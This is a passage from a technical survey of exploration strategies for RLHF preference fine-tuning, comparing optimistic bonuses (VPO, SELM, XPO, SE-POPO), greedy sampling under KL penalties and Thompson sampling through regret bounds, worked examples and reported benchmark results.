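where α is the weight on the KL penalty, as before. We can call the first term the implicit reward, ρ(x, y). The second is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in a comparison. DPO therefore adjusts the language model directly to minimise

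L(π) = −Σ log σ(ρ(x, y₊) − ρ(x, y₋)),

where y₊ is the preferred answer in each pair and y₋ the rejected one. In iterative DPO, developers repeat the cycle of sampling answers, labelling pairs and minimising this loss. It has no bonus, so it is the greedy method for comparisons.

### What an exact bonus requires

A bonus for comparisons has to measure uncertainty about differences in reward. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, define one for a finite class of N reward functions with values between 0 and 1. Take any two functions in the class and see how much they disagree about the gap between answers y₁ and y₂. Divide this by the square root of a small constant plus the sum of their squared disagreements on all the pairs compared so far. The uncertainty U(x, y₁, y₂) is the largest ratio that any two functions give, and the bonus is

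b = min{1, √β · U}, with β = 4e log(NT/δ),

where T is the number of rounds, δ is the permitted failure probability and e is 2.718. The optimistic reward of an answer is its fitted reward plus the average bonus for comparing it with answers from the current policy.

With a million reward functions, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.05, β is about 283. If no other data is informative about a pair, its bonus can stay at 1, the full range of the reward, until the label source has compared that pair about 283 times.

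Wu and colleagues prove that total regret grows only like log T, the same rate that Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh found under a KL penalty. They extend the result to other f-divergence penalties, which have the form E[f(π/π_ref)], where f is a convex function and the average is over answers from the reference model. The usual KL penalty has f(u) = u log u. The bound contains a constant that depends on f. This constant is 1 for the KL penalty, below 1 if the penalty also includes (u − 1)², and at least 1 for the forward KL divergence, which swaps the roles of the two models. Each version measures regret against the best policy under its own objective, so the smaller constant doesn't make the extra penalty better.

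U is hard to compute because it requires a search over pairs of reward functions for each pair of answers, and a new search whenever labels arrive. For a language model, each reward function is a network with billions of weights. Wu and colleagues acknowledge how much computation this takes and propose a method that doesn't use U. Their method samples answers more often when their probability under the best policy would change most if the estimated reward were slightly wrong. They prove that its shortfall eventually shrinks like 1/T.

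The experiments compared both methods on a synthetic problem with ten possible answers and linear rewards, where the bonus has a simple formula. The derivative-based method did better than the optimistic one, but following the fitted reward alone was also competitive. The optimistic method used a multiplier of 0.1 in place of √β, whereas the paper's formula for √β gives at least 5.7 when δ = 0.05. These experiments provide little evidence about language models.

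### Optimism inside the loss

An alternative is to choose a single reward function that both fits the comparisons and promises a high value. For a reward function r, let V(r) be the highest value of the penalised objective that any policy could reach if r were true. The first section showed that this maximum is α log Z, averaged over prompts. The optimistic fit then minimises

(loss on the comparisons) − κ V(r),

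where κ sets the strength of the optimism. This is a softer version of the search over a confidence set. Instead of excluding functions whose loss is too high, it lets a higher promised value make up for a somewhat higher loss. The idea comes from the same 1982 control method that Mete and colleagues adapted for learned dynamics.

As it stands, the formula has no solution. Adding a constant to all rewards leaves the loss unchanged and raises V(r) by that constant, so the total can fall without limit. In *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (VPO), Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) fix the constant by allowing only reward functions whose average is zero over answers from a fixed "calibration" policy, π_cal.

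This condition also makes V(r) easy to compute. Rearranging the closed form shows that, for every answer y,

α log Z(x) = r(x, y) − α log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)),

where π is the best policy under r. The left side doesn't depend on y, so we may average the right side over any answers we like. Averaging over answers from π_cal removes r and leaves

V(r) = −α E_cal[log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))].

Since π_ref is fixed, VPO's loss is the DPO loss plus one term:

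L(π) + κα E_cal[log π(y|x)].

The model has to explain the comparisons while giving answers from π_cal a low probability. (Reversing the sign of the extra term gives a pessimistic version for fixed datasets.)

*Self-Exploring Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method, SELM, with nearly the same loss as VPO. SELM leaves the reward functions unrestricted and measures the promised value relative to the average reward of the reference model's answers, so any added constant cancels. The result is VPO's extra term with π_cal = π_ref.

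A small example shows how lowering the probability of familiar answers can be a form of optimism. Suppose the reference model gives one answer 99% of the time and a rare answer 1% of the time. Nobody has compared the two, and the rare answer may be one point better, equally good or one point worse. With α = 0.1, the promised value relative to the reference model's average reward is as follows.

| Rare answer compared with familiar one | Promised value | Probability of rare answer under best policy |
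|---|---|---|
| One point better | 0.530 | 99.6% |
| Equally good | 0 | 1% |
| One point worse | 0.009 | Almost zero |

The DPO loss is the same in all three cases because there are no data. The extra term makes the learner assume that the rare answer is better, so the new policy produces it almost every time. Each time the rare answer then loses a comparison with the familiar one, the training loss rises by 1 more if the learner assumes "one point better" than if it assumes "one point worse". With κ = 5, the optimistic assumption starts with an advantage of 2.6, so the learner abandons it after three lost comparisons.

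In the example, the promised value is higher at both ends than in the middle, because the extra term rewards any departure from the reference model, including giving up on the rare answer. This is a weakness because a training run that starts at "equally good" gets no initial push in either direction and could settle at the wrong end. The theorems below assume that training finds the best solution, which small gradient steps can't guarantee.

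### What XPO and VPO guarantee

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, derive a similar term but prove a stronger guarantee. Their method, XPO, draws one answer in each pair from the current policy and the other, ỹ, from the reference model. After labelling the pair, it minimises

L(π) + κ Σ log π(ỹ|x),

where the sum runs over all the reference answers so far.

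The derivation starts from the same identity. For the best policy π\*, the quantity r − α log(π\*/π_ref) is the same for every answer to a prompt, and its average over prompts is the best achievable value. We can therefore calculate that value from the reference model's answers. Subtracting the value of another policy π, with implicit reward ρ, gives its exact shortfall:

α E_ref[log π − log π\*] + E_π[ρ − r] − E_ref[ρ − r].

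XPO's extra term lowers E_ref[log π], the only part of the first expectation that depends on π. The other two terms measure the model's error in predicting the reward gap between one of its own answers and one from the reference model, and XPO collects comparisons between exactly these kinds of answers. As with the earlier methods, a policy can be much worse than the best one only if the prediction error on its own outputs is large, and the next labels help to correct that error.

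The theorem assumes that the class Π of candidate models contains the best policy. It also assumes that total rewards lie between 0 and R and that implicit rewards are no larger than V_max in size. After T rounds, the best policy found then falls short of the optimum by at most a constant times

(V_max + R) e²ᴿ √(C log(|Π|T/δ) log²T / T).

C is the coverability of the class. It is the smallest number for which a single distribution of answers can be chosen so that no model in the class produces any answer more than C times as often as that distribution does. C is at most 2 if there are only two possible answers, but it could be very large for long texts. XPO uses validation data to pick the best of the policies it has tried, whereas PURE returns one at random.

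The bound contains no factor like e^(1/α), whereas DPO without an extra term can need that many rounds. Xie and colleagues construct a problem with two possible answers in which the reference model almost never gives the better one. For any α below about 0.087, there is a chance that every policy online DPO produces in the first ½ exp(1/(8α)) rounds falls short by at least 1/8, and this chance doesn't shrink as α does. At α = 0.01, that is about 134,000 rounds.

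VPO's theorem covers rewards that are linear in d features and bounds the total regret over T rounds by a quantity of order

exp(2B + B/α) √(M d T),

ignoring logarithms. B is a limit on the length of the weight vector, and M is the largest ratio of π_cal to π_ref for any answer. With B = 1 and α = 0.1, the exponential factor is about 163,000, and the number of rounds needed for a given average regret grows with its square. So the theorem doesn't rule out that VPO is as slow as DPO when the penalty is weak. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound for a version of SELM that differs somewhat from the one they tested. It grows exponentially with the largest log-ratio between a candidate policy and the reference model, which typically rises as α falls.

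Part of the difference may come from how the methods collect pairs. VPO draws both answers from the current policy. In the example above, that policy gives the rare answer 99.6% of the time, so about 99% of the pairs would contain the rare answer twice, and the learner would learn nothing from them. Under XPO, almost every pair would compare the rare answer with the familiar one. Xie and colleagues warn that drawing both answers from the current policy can prevent exploration when α is small.

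XPO's proof works token by token, but it requires deterministic dynamics, the same limit that Xiong and colleagues found for DPO over several turns.

### Can the bonus have no effect?

In *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, Li, Oh and Li (2025) argue that the theory behind these methods fails. They state in a lemma that, under a KL penalty, fitting the comparisons with the bonus κV(r) leads to the same set of policies as fitting them without it.

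The proof takes two steps. First, it replaces V(r) with its formula,

V(r) = α E_x[log E_ref[exp(r(x, y)/α)]].

Then it substitutes the implicit reward, α log(π/π_ref), for r. The exponential becomes π/π_ref, and its average over answers from the reference model is the sum of all the probabilities under π, which is 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the bonus is zero for every policy and only the ordinary DPO loss remains.

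The algebra is correct, but the substitution restricts which reward functions are considered. The full reward is the implicit reward plus α log Z(x), and the proof drops the second term. This doesn't affect the loss on comparisons, where the term cancels, but it does affect V(r), which is the average of that term. Dropping it leaves only reward functions with Z(x) = 1, for which V(r) is zero. If r is unrestricted, the optimistic fit has no solution, as shown above.

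The lemma shows that a promised value has no meaning for comparisons until the constant is fixed. VPO, SELM and XPO all fix it, but not by setting Z(x) to 1. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, and a new policy gives them 90% and 10% of the time. The lemma's bonus takes the logarithm of an average, log(0.5 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 0.2), which is 0. The three methods average the logarithms instead, and 0.5 log 1.8 + 0.5 log 0.2 is −0.51, so their loss distinguishes the new policy from the reference model.

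Li and colleagues attribute the failing formula to Zhang and colleagues and to Cen and colleagues, but acknowledge in their appendix that the losses differ in practice. They note that SELM subtracts the reference model's reward, which leaves a non-zero term. They object that VPO's implementation uses rejected answers in place of π_cal, and that nothing ensures that these answers have an average reward of zero. With a fixed π_cal, we can always shift the rewards to make their average zero. But the rejected answers change as the policy changes, so Cen and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this substitution. The appendix's only objection to XPO is that its derivation can't extend beyond the KL penalty.

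The guarantees also contradict a broad reading of the lemma, in which XPO's extra term never changes the solution. XPO would then just be DPO with one answer in each pair drawn from the reference model. Xie and colleagues note that offline DPO, which draws both answers from the reference model, also fails on their two-answer problem. Yet they prove a bound for XPO without the exponential dependence on 1/α.

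The objection is stronger for other penalties. Li and colleagues show that for the forward KL divergence and the Hellinger distance, the same formula is highest when the new policy equals the reference model. Using it as a bonus therefore discourages exploration. These results also leave out the constant, so they apply only to developers who do the same.

### A bonus that favours rare answers

The repair of Li and colleagues starts from a condition that a bonus should meet. The more often past policies have produced an answer, the less the bonus should raise that answer's probability. Because the mixture of past policies is hard to compute, they use the reference model instead. Under a KL penalty, a simple family of bonuses meets the condition:

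E_ref[g(π(y|x))], for any function g that falls as π rises.

The experiments use g = −π, g = 1/π and g = arctanh(1 − π), along with versions for the other two penalties. Setting g = −log π gives the terms in SELM and XPO, so by this standard both methods were already optimistic in practice.

The condition treats an answer as uncertain if the reference model rarely gives it, even if the label source has already compared it a thousand times. Only the growing weight of the comparisons in the loss corrects this. Meeting the condition doesn't imply a bound on regret.

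Li and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-Instruct-v0.3 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model over three rounds, using a reward model to supply the comparisons. They applied their bonus only to rejected answers, to avoid making preferred answers less likely. The table shows the percentage of held-out prompts on which each method beat its starting model under a KL penalty.

| Method | Mistral | Llama 3 8B |
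|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 78.4 | 73.1 |
| Lemma's formula | 78.4 | 73.1 |
| SELM | 77.6 | 74.2 |
| XPO | 79.7 | 72.4 |
| VPO | 78.6 | 71.6 |
| New bonus, g = −π | 81.0 | 74.3 |
| New bonus, g = 1/π | 80.0 | 74.8 |
| New bonus, g = arctanh(1 − π) | 79.7 | 75.0 |

The lemma's formula matches DPO exactly, as it should when the bonus is zero. Under the other two penalties, the formula did worse than DPO in three of four comparisons. The new bonuses beat DPO by one to three points, while the older methods beat it in only half the cases. The diversity of the answers hardly changed. For instance, the share of distinct word pairs was 0.270 with DPO and between 0.269 and 0.274 with the new bonuses.

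A separate test was better suited to exploration. Li and colleagues started with 17,000 mathematics problems and removed about 5,000 that the reference model, Qwen2.5-7B, could solve within two attempts. They trained on the remaining 12,000 and used a program to check the answers. The scores are the percentage of test problems solved at least once in 16 attempts.

| Training | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2025 |
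|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 89.8 | 57.8 | 23.2 |
| DPO with a new bonus | 92.8–93.0 | 64.6–65.8 | 28.2–29.5 |

These gains are larger and appear with all three bonuses. This fits the theory's prediction that optimism helps most when the reference model rarely gives the right answer. The test did not include SELM or XPO, so it doesn't show that the new bonuses explore better than −log π.

### When one answer always wins

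All the bounds above for comparisons with unrestricted reward ranges contain an exponential factor, such as e²ᴿ for XPO. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace this factor to the shape of the logistic function. Suppose two good answers have rewards of 9 and 10, and the label source compares each with a poor answer whose reward is 0. The first loses about once in 8,100 comparisons and the second about once in 22,000, so telling them apart this way would take tens of thousands of labels. If the two good answers are compared with each other, the better one wins 73% of the time, and a few dozen labels would usually be enough.

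Drawing one answer from the reference model can therefore become a handicap for XPO. It ensures informative pairs at the start, but once the current policy beats the reference model almost every time, the labels provide little information about how to improve the policy further.

Chen and colleagues change both the opponent and the bonus. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, works in stages. Within a stage, a fixed policy supplies the second answer in each pair. The policy learned in that stage then becomes the opponent in the next. The bonus is no longer the promised reward but the promised win rate against the opponent,

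E[σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))],

where y comes from the best policy under r and y′ from the opponent. A win rate can't exceed 1, so an implausibly large reward for one answer adds little.

The proof relies on a lemma that converts win rates into rewards. Let y\* be the best answer. If y is at most one point better than the opponent's answer y′, then

r(y\*) − r(y) ≤ 20R × [P(y\* beats y′) − P(y beats y′)].

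The factor is 20R rather than exponential in R. The lemma's condition fails while the opponent is weak, but a learner that nearly maximises its win rate against a weak opponent must be better than that opponent by at least a constant amount. After about R stages, the opponent is good enough for the lemma to apply.

SE-POPO's bound then implies that the number of labels needed to come within ε of the best reward is of order dR⁷/ε², ignoring logarithms. XPO's bound implies a number that grows like e⁴ᴿ/ε². At R = 5, R⁷ is about 78,000 and e⁴ᴿ is about 485 million. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the main proof for SE-POPO assumes that preference probabilities are linear in d features. Sharply skewed preferences might require many features to describe this way, which would increase d and offset some of SE-POPO's advantage. The theorem also requires the KL penalty to shrink towards zero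 as the number of rounds grows.

In practice, Chen and colleagues simplify the bonus, because computing it exactly requires generating new answers throughout training. The simplified version uses only the opponent's answers:

E[σ(−α log(π(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x)))].

Like XPO's term, this one lowers the probability of answers from another policy, but its effect weakens once those answers are very unlikely. A nearly identical bound on win-rate regret provably holds for this version when α is small.

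They also tested the choice of opponent alone, using iterative DPO without a bonus. After three rounds, the win rate against the starting model was 91.2% when both answers came from the current policy and 89.4% when one came from the reference model. This supports their concern about a fixed weak opponent, although Xie and colleagues' warning about drawing both answers from the current policy applies to problems that the starting model can hardly solve. XPO's theory also allows drawing the opponent from a mixture of past policies, which might avoid both problems.

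### Gains on a common benchmark

Four of the methods have results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of instructions for which a GPT-4 model judges each answer against one from a fixed baseline model. The win rates below are corrected for answer length. Each row compares methods within one paper, since training data and reward models differ between papers.

| Extra term | Tested by | Starting model | Iterative DPO | With extra term |
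|---|---|---|---|---|
| SELM | Zhang and colleagues | Zephyr-7B-SFT | 22.2 | 24.3 |
| SELM | Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 33.2 | 34.7 |
| XPO | Xie and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Flow-SFT | 27.3 | 29.4 |
| XPO | Chen and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-SFT | 36.1 | 38.2 |
| SE-POPO | Chen and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-SFT | 36.1 | 40.1 |
| New bonuses | Li and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-SFT | 25.7 | 24.9–28.3 |

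Most of the improvement comes from iterative DPO, which raised the win rate from 9.1% to 27.3% in Xie and colleagues' experiment. XPO's optimistic term added two points. Xie and colleagues caution that changing the random seed can shift the win rate by three or four points, so most of these differences would not be convincing on their own. Nearly all of them favor optimism, however, so a small benefit is likely.

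XPO also scored 27.2 against DPO's 24.9 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user questions. On GSM8K, DPO scored 72.9%, slightly below the starting model, while XPO scored 76.0%. Another DPO model used a simple form of exploration, generating four times as many answers and keeping the best and worst of eight for each prompt. It scored higher than XPO on AlpacaEval (31.7) but lower on Arena-Hard (23.1).

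Chen and colleagues argue that public benchmarks are a poor test because their judge differs from the source of the training labels. They prefer to use the training reward model to score responses to held-out prompts. By that measure, the win rates were 72.4% for DPO, 73.0% for XPO and 73.3% for SE-POPO, so SE-POPO's gain over DPO was less than one point.

The extra terms can also make answers longer. Chen and colleagues found that XPO and SE-POPO produced answers about 4% longer than DPO's, and they suggest that lowering the probability of familiar answers encourages length. Zhang and colleagues report that SELM behaves almost exactly like DPO when the coefficient on its optimism term is 0.0001 and becomes less effective when the coefficient is too large.

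## Would greedy or random sampling do as well?

The gains from optimism on language models were small. These models already sample their answers at random, and perhaps most of their exploration comes from this. Unlike the laboratory in the earlier example, which gave up on design C for good, a policy with a KL penalty keeps some chance of producing any answer that the reference model can produce.

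Greedy sampling relies on this. The learner fits a reward function, finds the KL-penalised policy that would be best if the fit were correct, and draws the next samples from that policy, with no bonus. Suppose the reference model makes the three protein designs equally often and α = 0.1. If the fitted rewards are 0.60 for A, 0.70 for B and 0.45 for C, greedy sampling makes C 6% of the time. As new labels lower the estimate for B to its true value of 0.50, C's share rises to 14%. Over 100 labels, C would probably get ten or more, enough to raise its estimate to about 0.70 and show that it is the best design.

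At α = 0.01, as noted earlier, the model would almost never produce C, so the laboratory would not learn the truth about it.

### How a penalty can replace a bonus

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, turned this observation into a theorem. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the factor exp(r(x)/α) in the closed-form solution lies between 1 and e^(1/α), and so does Z. The best policy under any reward function therefore satisfies

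e^(−1/α) ≤ p(x)/p_ref(x) ≤ e^(1/α).

The greedy algorithm compares one answer from the greedy policy with one from the reference model, then refits the reward. Its total regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds T. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had already proved this rate for an optimistic method. The greedy algorithm's regret bound has an extra factor exponential in 1/α, and it still contains the eluder dimension.

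Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, removed the eluder dimension. For numerical labels and a class of |F| candidate reward functions, they prove that greedy sampling has a total regret of at most a constant times

(1/α) e^(2/α) × log T × log(|F|T/δ),

with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof has three steps:

1. The penalised objective is smooth, so the regret in round t is at most 1/α times the mean squared error of the fitted reward. The mean is over samples from a policy that lies between the greedy one and the best one.
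2. That policy produces no sample more than e^(2/α) times as often as any earlier greedy policy did. The fit's squared errors under the t − 1 earlier policies add up to at most a constant times log(|F|T/δ), because those policies supplied the labels. The error under the new policy is at most e^(2/α) times their average.
3. Adding up 1/(t − 1) over all rounds gives log T.

The bound doesn't need the eluder dimension because the old policies already produced everything the new one can, if less often.

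Greedy sampling can still miss good answers. Suppose one of a million possible answers has a reward of 1, the others have 0, and the reference model gives each equally often. At α = 1, the penalty is strong enough that even the best policy would give the good answer only about 2.7 times in a million. Missing it would lower the score by less than a millionth of a point per round, so there is little to gain from finding it.

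Both theorems assume that the class contains the true reward function and that the learner can sample exactly from the closed-form policy, which is difficult for diffusion models. They also cover only single decisions, not conversations over several turns.

### The cost of a weak penalty

The regret bound for greedy sampling contains e^(2/α) log T where the bound for the optimistic method has the eluder dimension d. Ignoring constants, greedy sampling has the better guarantee if d is larger. With 10,000 rounds, e^(2/α) log T is 68 at α = 1, about 500 at α = 0.5 and 4.5 billion at α = 0.1. The optimistic method also has a bound of order √(dT), which doesn't get worse as the penalty weakens.

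If rewards run from 0 to R, the exponent becomes 2R/α, so the range of the reward matters as much as α. An aesthetic scale from 1 to 10 has a range of 9, which makes the factor about 66 million at α = 1.

Wu, Yang and colleagues leave open whether greedy sampling needs an exponential factor. A two-answer example suggests it does. Suppose a familiar answer has reward 0, a rare one has reward 1, and the reference model gives the rare one with probability e^(−1/(2α)). At α = 0.1, the reference model gives the rare answer one time in 148, but the best policy gives it more than 99% of the time.

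If the first fit assigns both answers the same reward, greedy sampling keeps drawing answers from the reference model until the rare one turns up. This takes about 150 rounds at α = 0.1, 22,000 at α = 0.05 and 72 billion at α = 0.02, with a regret of about 0.5 per round. An optimistic learner that gives the unseen answer a reward of 1 would almost certainly try it in the first round. Xie and colleagues used a similar problem to show that online DPO can fail.

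Optimism avoids the exponential factor. For K unrelated options, *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) gives an optimistic algorithm with regret of order (K/α) log² T, apart from smaller factors, and proves that no algorithm can in general do better than (K/α) log T. As the penalty weakens, the algorithm's regret therefore grows only in proportion to 1/α.

A rough calculation shows when a bonus could matter. Suppose a type of sample scores g points above the rest and makes up a fraction p of the reference model's output. The best policy produces it often only if p is larger than about e^(−g/α). With n labels, greedy sampling will probably find it without a bonus if p is larger than 1/n. A bonus is therefore most useful when p is roughly between e^(−g/α) and 1/n, which is possible only if g/α exceeds log n.

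With 15,360 labels and a gain of one point, this requires α to be below about 0.10. With 2,000 protein labels and a gain of 0.2, α must be below 0.026, and Uehara and colleagues list a KL parameter of 0.01 for proteins. The calculation favors greedy sampling, because a fit that underestimates the rare type's reward makes that type even rarer.

The direct tests are tiny. Wang and colleagues compared greedy sampling with an upper confidence bound on a problem with three contexts, three actions and five candidate reward functions, varying the KL penalty weight α from 2 down to 0.0005. Greedy sampling had much lower regret when the penalty was strong or moderate, but the upper confidence bound did better when it was weak. Wu, Yang and colleagues used six actions and α = 1, and found that greedy sampling did slightly worse than optimism. Their bonus multipliers were only 0.3 and 0.5, which may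 explain the disagreement. SEIKO's greedy baseline doesn't resolve the question, because it had no KL penalty.

### Drawing one plausible reward function

Thompson sampling also explores at random, but more where the learner is less certain. The learner draws one reward function from its posterior, the probability distribution over reward functions given the labels so far. It acts as if that function were true, collects a label, updates the posterior and draws again.

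For the three designs, with a label noise of 0.4 and no prior preference, the posteriors are normal distributions around the mean labels, with standard deviations of 0.04 for A and 0.2 for B and C. B has the highest sampled value in 64% of draws, A in 24% and C in 12%, so the laboratory tests C about once in every eight labels even before B's estimate falls. The learner no longer needs the multiplier √β, but it must have a posterior to draw from.

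If the prior is right, the drawn function and the true function have the same distribution given the data, so their best values are equal on average. This equality replaces the upper bound in the earlier proofs, and the rest of the argument is the same.

Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, apply this argument to comparisons between rollouts of H steps. In each round the learner samples a value function, follows the policy that is best under it, and compares that policy's rollout with one from the previous round's policy. After T rounds, the regret is of order H√(dβT), where d is a version of the eluder dimension and β grows with the logarithm of the size of the function class. There is no KL penalty.

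The guarantee is weaker than it looks because β contains the square of a constant κ, which is large when preferences are nearly certain. Feng and Fu give κ = 2 for the logistic function, but by their own definition κ must be larger than e^H when total rewards can reach H. For ten steps, e^H is more than 22,000. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, note the same exponential growth for linear rewards.

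The theorem also requires a function class large enough to contain every function the posterior can produce. Feng and Fu acknowledge that enlarging a finite class to do this can make the regret bound grow in proportion to T, in which case the bound guarantees nothing. They name computing the posterior as the bottleneck.

### Fine-tuning a model to produce the draws

Even with a posterior, Thompson sampling has to find the best sample under each drawn function, which is impossible to do exactly over all texts or proteins. Menet, Terzić and colleagues (2025), in *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, skip this search. Their method, ToSFiT, fine-tunes a language model so that it produces each output about as often as that output would win a Thompson draw. It maximises

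E[μ(x) + σ(x) √(−2 log π(x))],

where μ(x) and σ(x) are the mean and standard deviation of the reward from a Gaussian process, and π(x) is the probability that the model produces x. An output that the model gives 1% of the time gets a bonus of 3.0 standard deviations, and a one-in-a-million output gets 5.3. ToSFiT is therefore a hybrid, since it approximates Thompson sampling by maximising an optimistic reward.

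In each round, the standard version generates 16 candidates, takes one gradient step and labels one candidate. A small learning rate, not a KL penalty, keeps the model near its starting point. The regret bound is the sum of two terms. The first grows roughly like √T for a linear reward, and the second is the total amount by which the fine-tuned model falls short of the objective's maximum. The second term is not guaranteed to stay small, and Menet and colleagues give this as the reason to start from a good pretrained model and change it slowly.

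They tested ToSFiT on three tasks, with language models of 0.7 to 8 billion parameters and 25 random seeds:

- **Text.** The model writes a help-page answer about resetting a password, and an embedding model scores how closely it matches a hidden answer.
- **Proteins.** The model proposes amino-acid sequences, and a formula scores their stability.
- **Quantum circuits.** The model writes code for a six-qubit circuit, which scores higher if it prepares a state with lower energy.

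ToSFiT found the best samples for a given number of labels on all three tasks, ahead of seven other methods, including a greedy one and one that rewards randomness. The greedy method uses the same Gaussian process and the same update as ToSFiT but maximises μ(x) alone. On the circuits, it also lost much of its diversity. The second adds a reward for randomness without regard to uncertainty, and Menet and colleagues tuned the strength of that reward for each task.

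This is cleaner evidence for a bonus in the training objective than SEIKO's experiments provide, but it doesn't test greedy sampling with a KL penalty, because rewarding randomness pulls the model towards all possible outputs equally, while a KL penalty pulls it towards sensible ones.

Fine-tuning made each step on the protein task take 19% longer. ToSFiT also depended on a strong starting point. When the researchers left the number of qubits out of the prompt, the circuits were much worse. The method still uses a hand-set multiplier, since the researchers enlarged the fitted prior uncertainty by a factor of 4 to encourage exploration.

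### Choosing which answers to compare

A developer can also train the language model on the best guess of the reward and use uncertainty only to decide which answers to label. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, tested this with epistemic networks, the single-model alternative to an ensemble described earlier. For each prompt, Gemini Nano wrote 100 answers, and one of four rules picked two for comparison:

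- Passive sampling picks two at random.
- Boltzmann exploration favours answers with a high predicted reward and ignores uncertainty.
- Infomax picks the pair whose outcome the network is least sure about.
- Double Thompson sampling draws two plausible reward functions and takes the best answer under each.

A larger reward model, based on Gemini Pro, replaced human raters. Double Thompson sampling needed far fewer comparisons than passive sampling or Boltzmann exploration to reach high win rates. It also beat infomax, which can use labels to learn exactly how bad a poor answer is. The researchers used the learned reward model only to pick the best of 100 answers and did not train the language model.

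In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, updating both the reward model and the language model after every 64 comparisons. They used an ensemble of 100 small networks, which added less than 5% to the number of parameters, to choose the most uncertain pair among 16 answers to each prompt. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the language model did as well as one trained offline on 200,000.

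The tenfold saving in labels combines the effects of updating the model as comparisons are collected and using uncertainty to choose which two answers to compare. The offline method does neither and collects all its comparisons from the original model. A fairer baseline updates as often as the uncertainty method but picks the two answers at random. It did much better than offline training, though not as well as the uncertainty method, so the saving from uncertainty alone must be less than tenfold. Asghari and colleagues show this comparison in curves and give no separate figure for that saving. They put the gains in earlier work on active exploration at two to five times.

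They also project a thousandfold saving at a million labels. The projection extends a fitted curve for offline training from 200,000 labels to a billion. The labels again came from a reward model, which also scored the results.

The 2026 method chooses pairs in much the same way as infomax, which performed worse than double Thompson sampling in 2024. Infomax may waste fewer labels when the language model improves during training, because fewer of the candidate answers are then poor.

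### Three rules compared

| Rule | Extra computation | Uncertainty estimate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy sampling with a KL penalty | None | Not needed | Strong theory when the penalty is strong, but direct tests only on toy problems |
| Thompson sampling | Posterior draws or an ensemble | Must give plausible functions realistic probabilities | Fewer labels than rules without uncertainty, in tests with simulated labels |
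| Upper confidence bound | A bonus for every sample | Must rarely fall below the true reward | Best theory when the penalty is weak, but small or unclear gains on large models |

The extra computation need not be large. For linear rewards, Li, Qian and colleagues update the estimate and its uncertainty once per label, so the total work grows in proportion to the number of labels. The earlier active method of Das and colleagues refits to all the labels each time, so its total work grows with the square of that number.

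If the uncertainty estimate is far too wide for one odd type of sample, an upper confidence bound favours that type until labels narrow the estimate. Thompson sampling spreads its choices more, because a wide distribution produces low draws as well as high ones. If the estimate is too narrow, both rules behave almost greedily, and most exploration then comes from the randomness the KL penalty provides. A developer who can't trust the uncertainty estimate therefore has a reason not to make α very small.

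Greedy sampling is the sensible default when the KL penalty is moderate and the reference model already produces good samples fairly often. Using uncertainty to choose which samples to label adds little overhead, and experiments support it better than adding a bonus to the training reward. None of these experiments compares all three rules on a large generative model with the same KL penalty.

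## Does optimism protect against over-optimisation, when other methods subtract uncertainty?

Over-optimisation starts when a learned reward overestimates some samples and fine-tuning moves the model towards them. An optimistic bonus seems to make this worse. Chen and colleagues write that it leads to overestimates of uncertain rewards, which push the model to explore. Pessimistic methods instead subtract the uncertainty from the predicted reward, or use the least favourable reward function that still fits the data, so the model stays away from samples for which the learned reward is unreliable.

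Both approaches have sound proofs. Which one is right depends on whether anyone will label the model's next samples.

### The three designs under pessimism

The fitted rewards for designs A, B and C are 0.60, 0.70 and 0.45, with uncertainties of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.50. Their true values are 0.60, 0.50 and 0.80.

| Rule | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | First choice | True value of first choice | Regret over 100 new labels |
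|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.45 | B | 0.50 | 20.5 |
| Optimistic | 0.70 | 1.20 | 0.95 | B | 0.50 | 2.1 |
| Pessimistic | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.05 | A | 0.60 | 20.0 |

If the laboratory has to choose a design now and can't run any more tests, pessimism does best. It picks A, which is safe but not the best design, while the other two rules pick B, which performs worse than predicted.

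If the laboratory can buy 100 more labels, pessimism does almost as badly as greedy refitting. With pessimism, the laboratory uses every label on A, and each one makes A look a little safer. It never tests B or C again, so it never learns that C is better.

The proofs show the same contrast. Write ĝ(x) for the uncertainty about sample x, and suppose that the true reward always lies within ĝ(x) of the prediction r̂(x). Let x be the sample with the highest value of r̂ − ĝ, and let z be any other sample. Then

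r(x) ≥ r̂(x) − ĝ(x) ≥ r̂(z) − ĝ(z) ≥ r(z) − 2ĝ(z).

So a pessimistic choice falls short of z by at most twice the uncertainty about z. This bound is useful when the data already cover some good samples, because the choice will be nearly as good as the best of those. It is weak for a sample like C, and a pessimistic learner does nothing to reduce its uncertainty about C.

An optimistic choice falls short of the best sample by at most twice the uncertainty about the chosen sample. That uncertainty can be large, but labelling the sample reduces it. Without another label, the learner is left with the choice whose reward is most uncertain.

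Cen and colleagues follow this division in VPO, which uses one sign for its extra term when labels keep arriving and the opposite sign when the dataset is fixed. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which studies fixed datasets, likewise says that online collection lets the learner gather data on high-quality policies but costs more.

### Methods that subtract uncertainty

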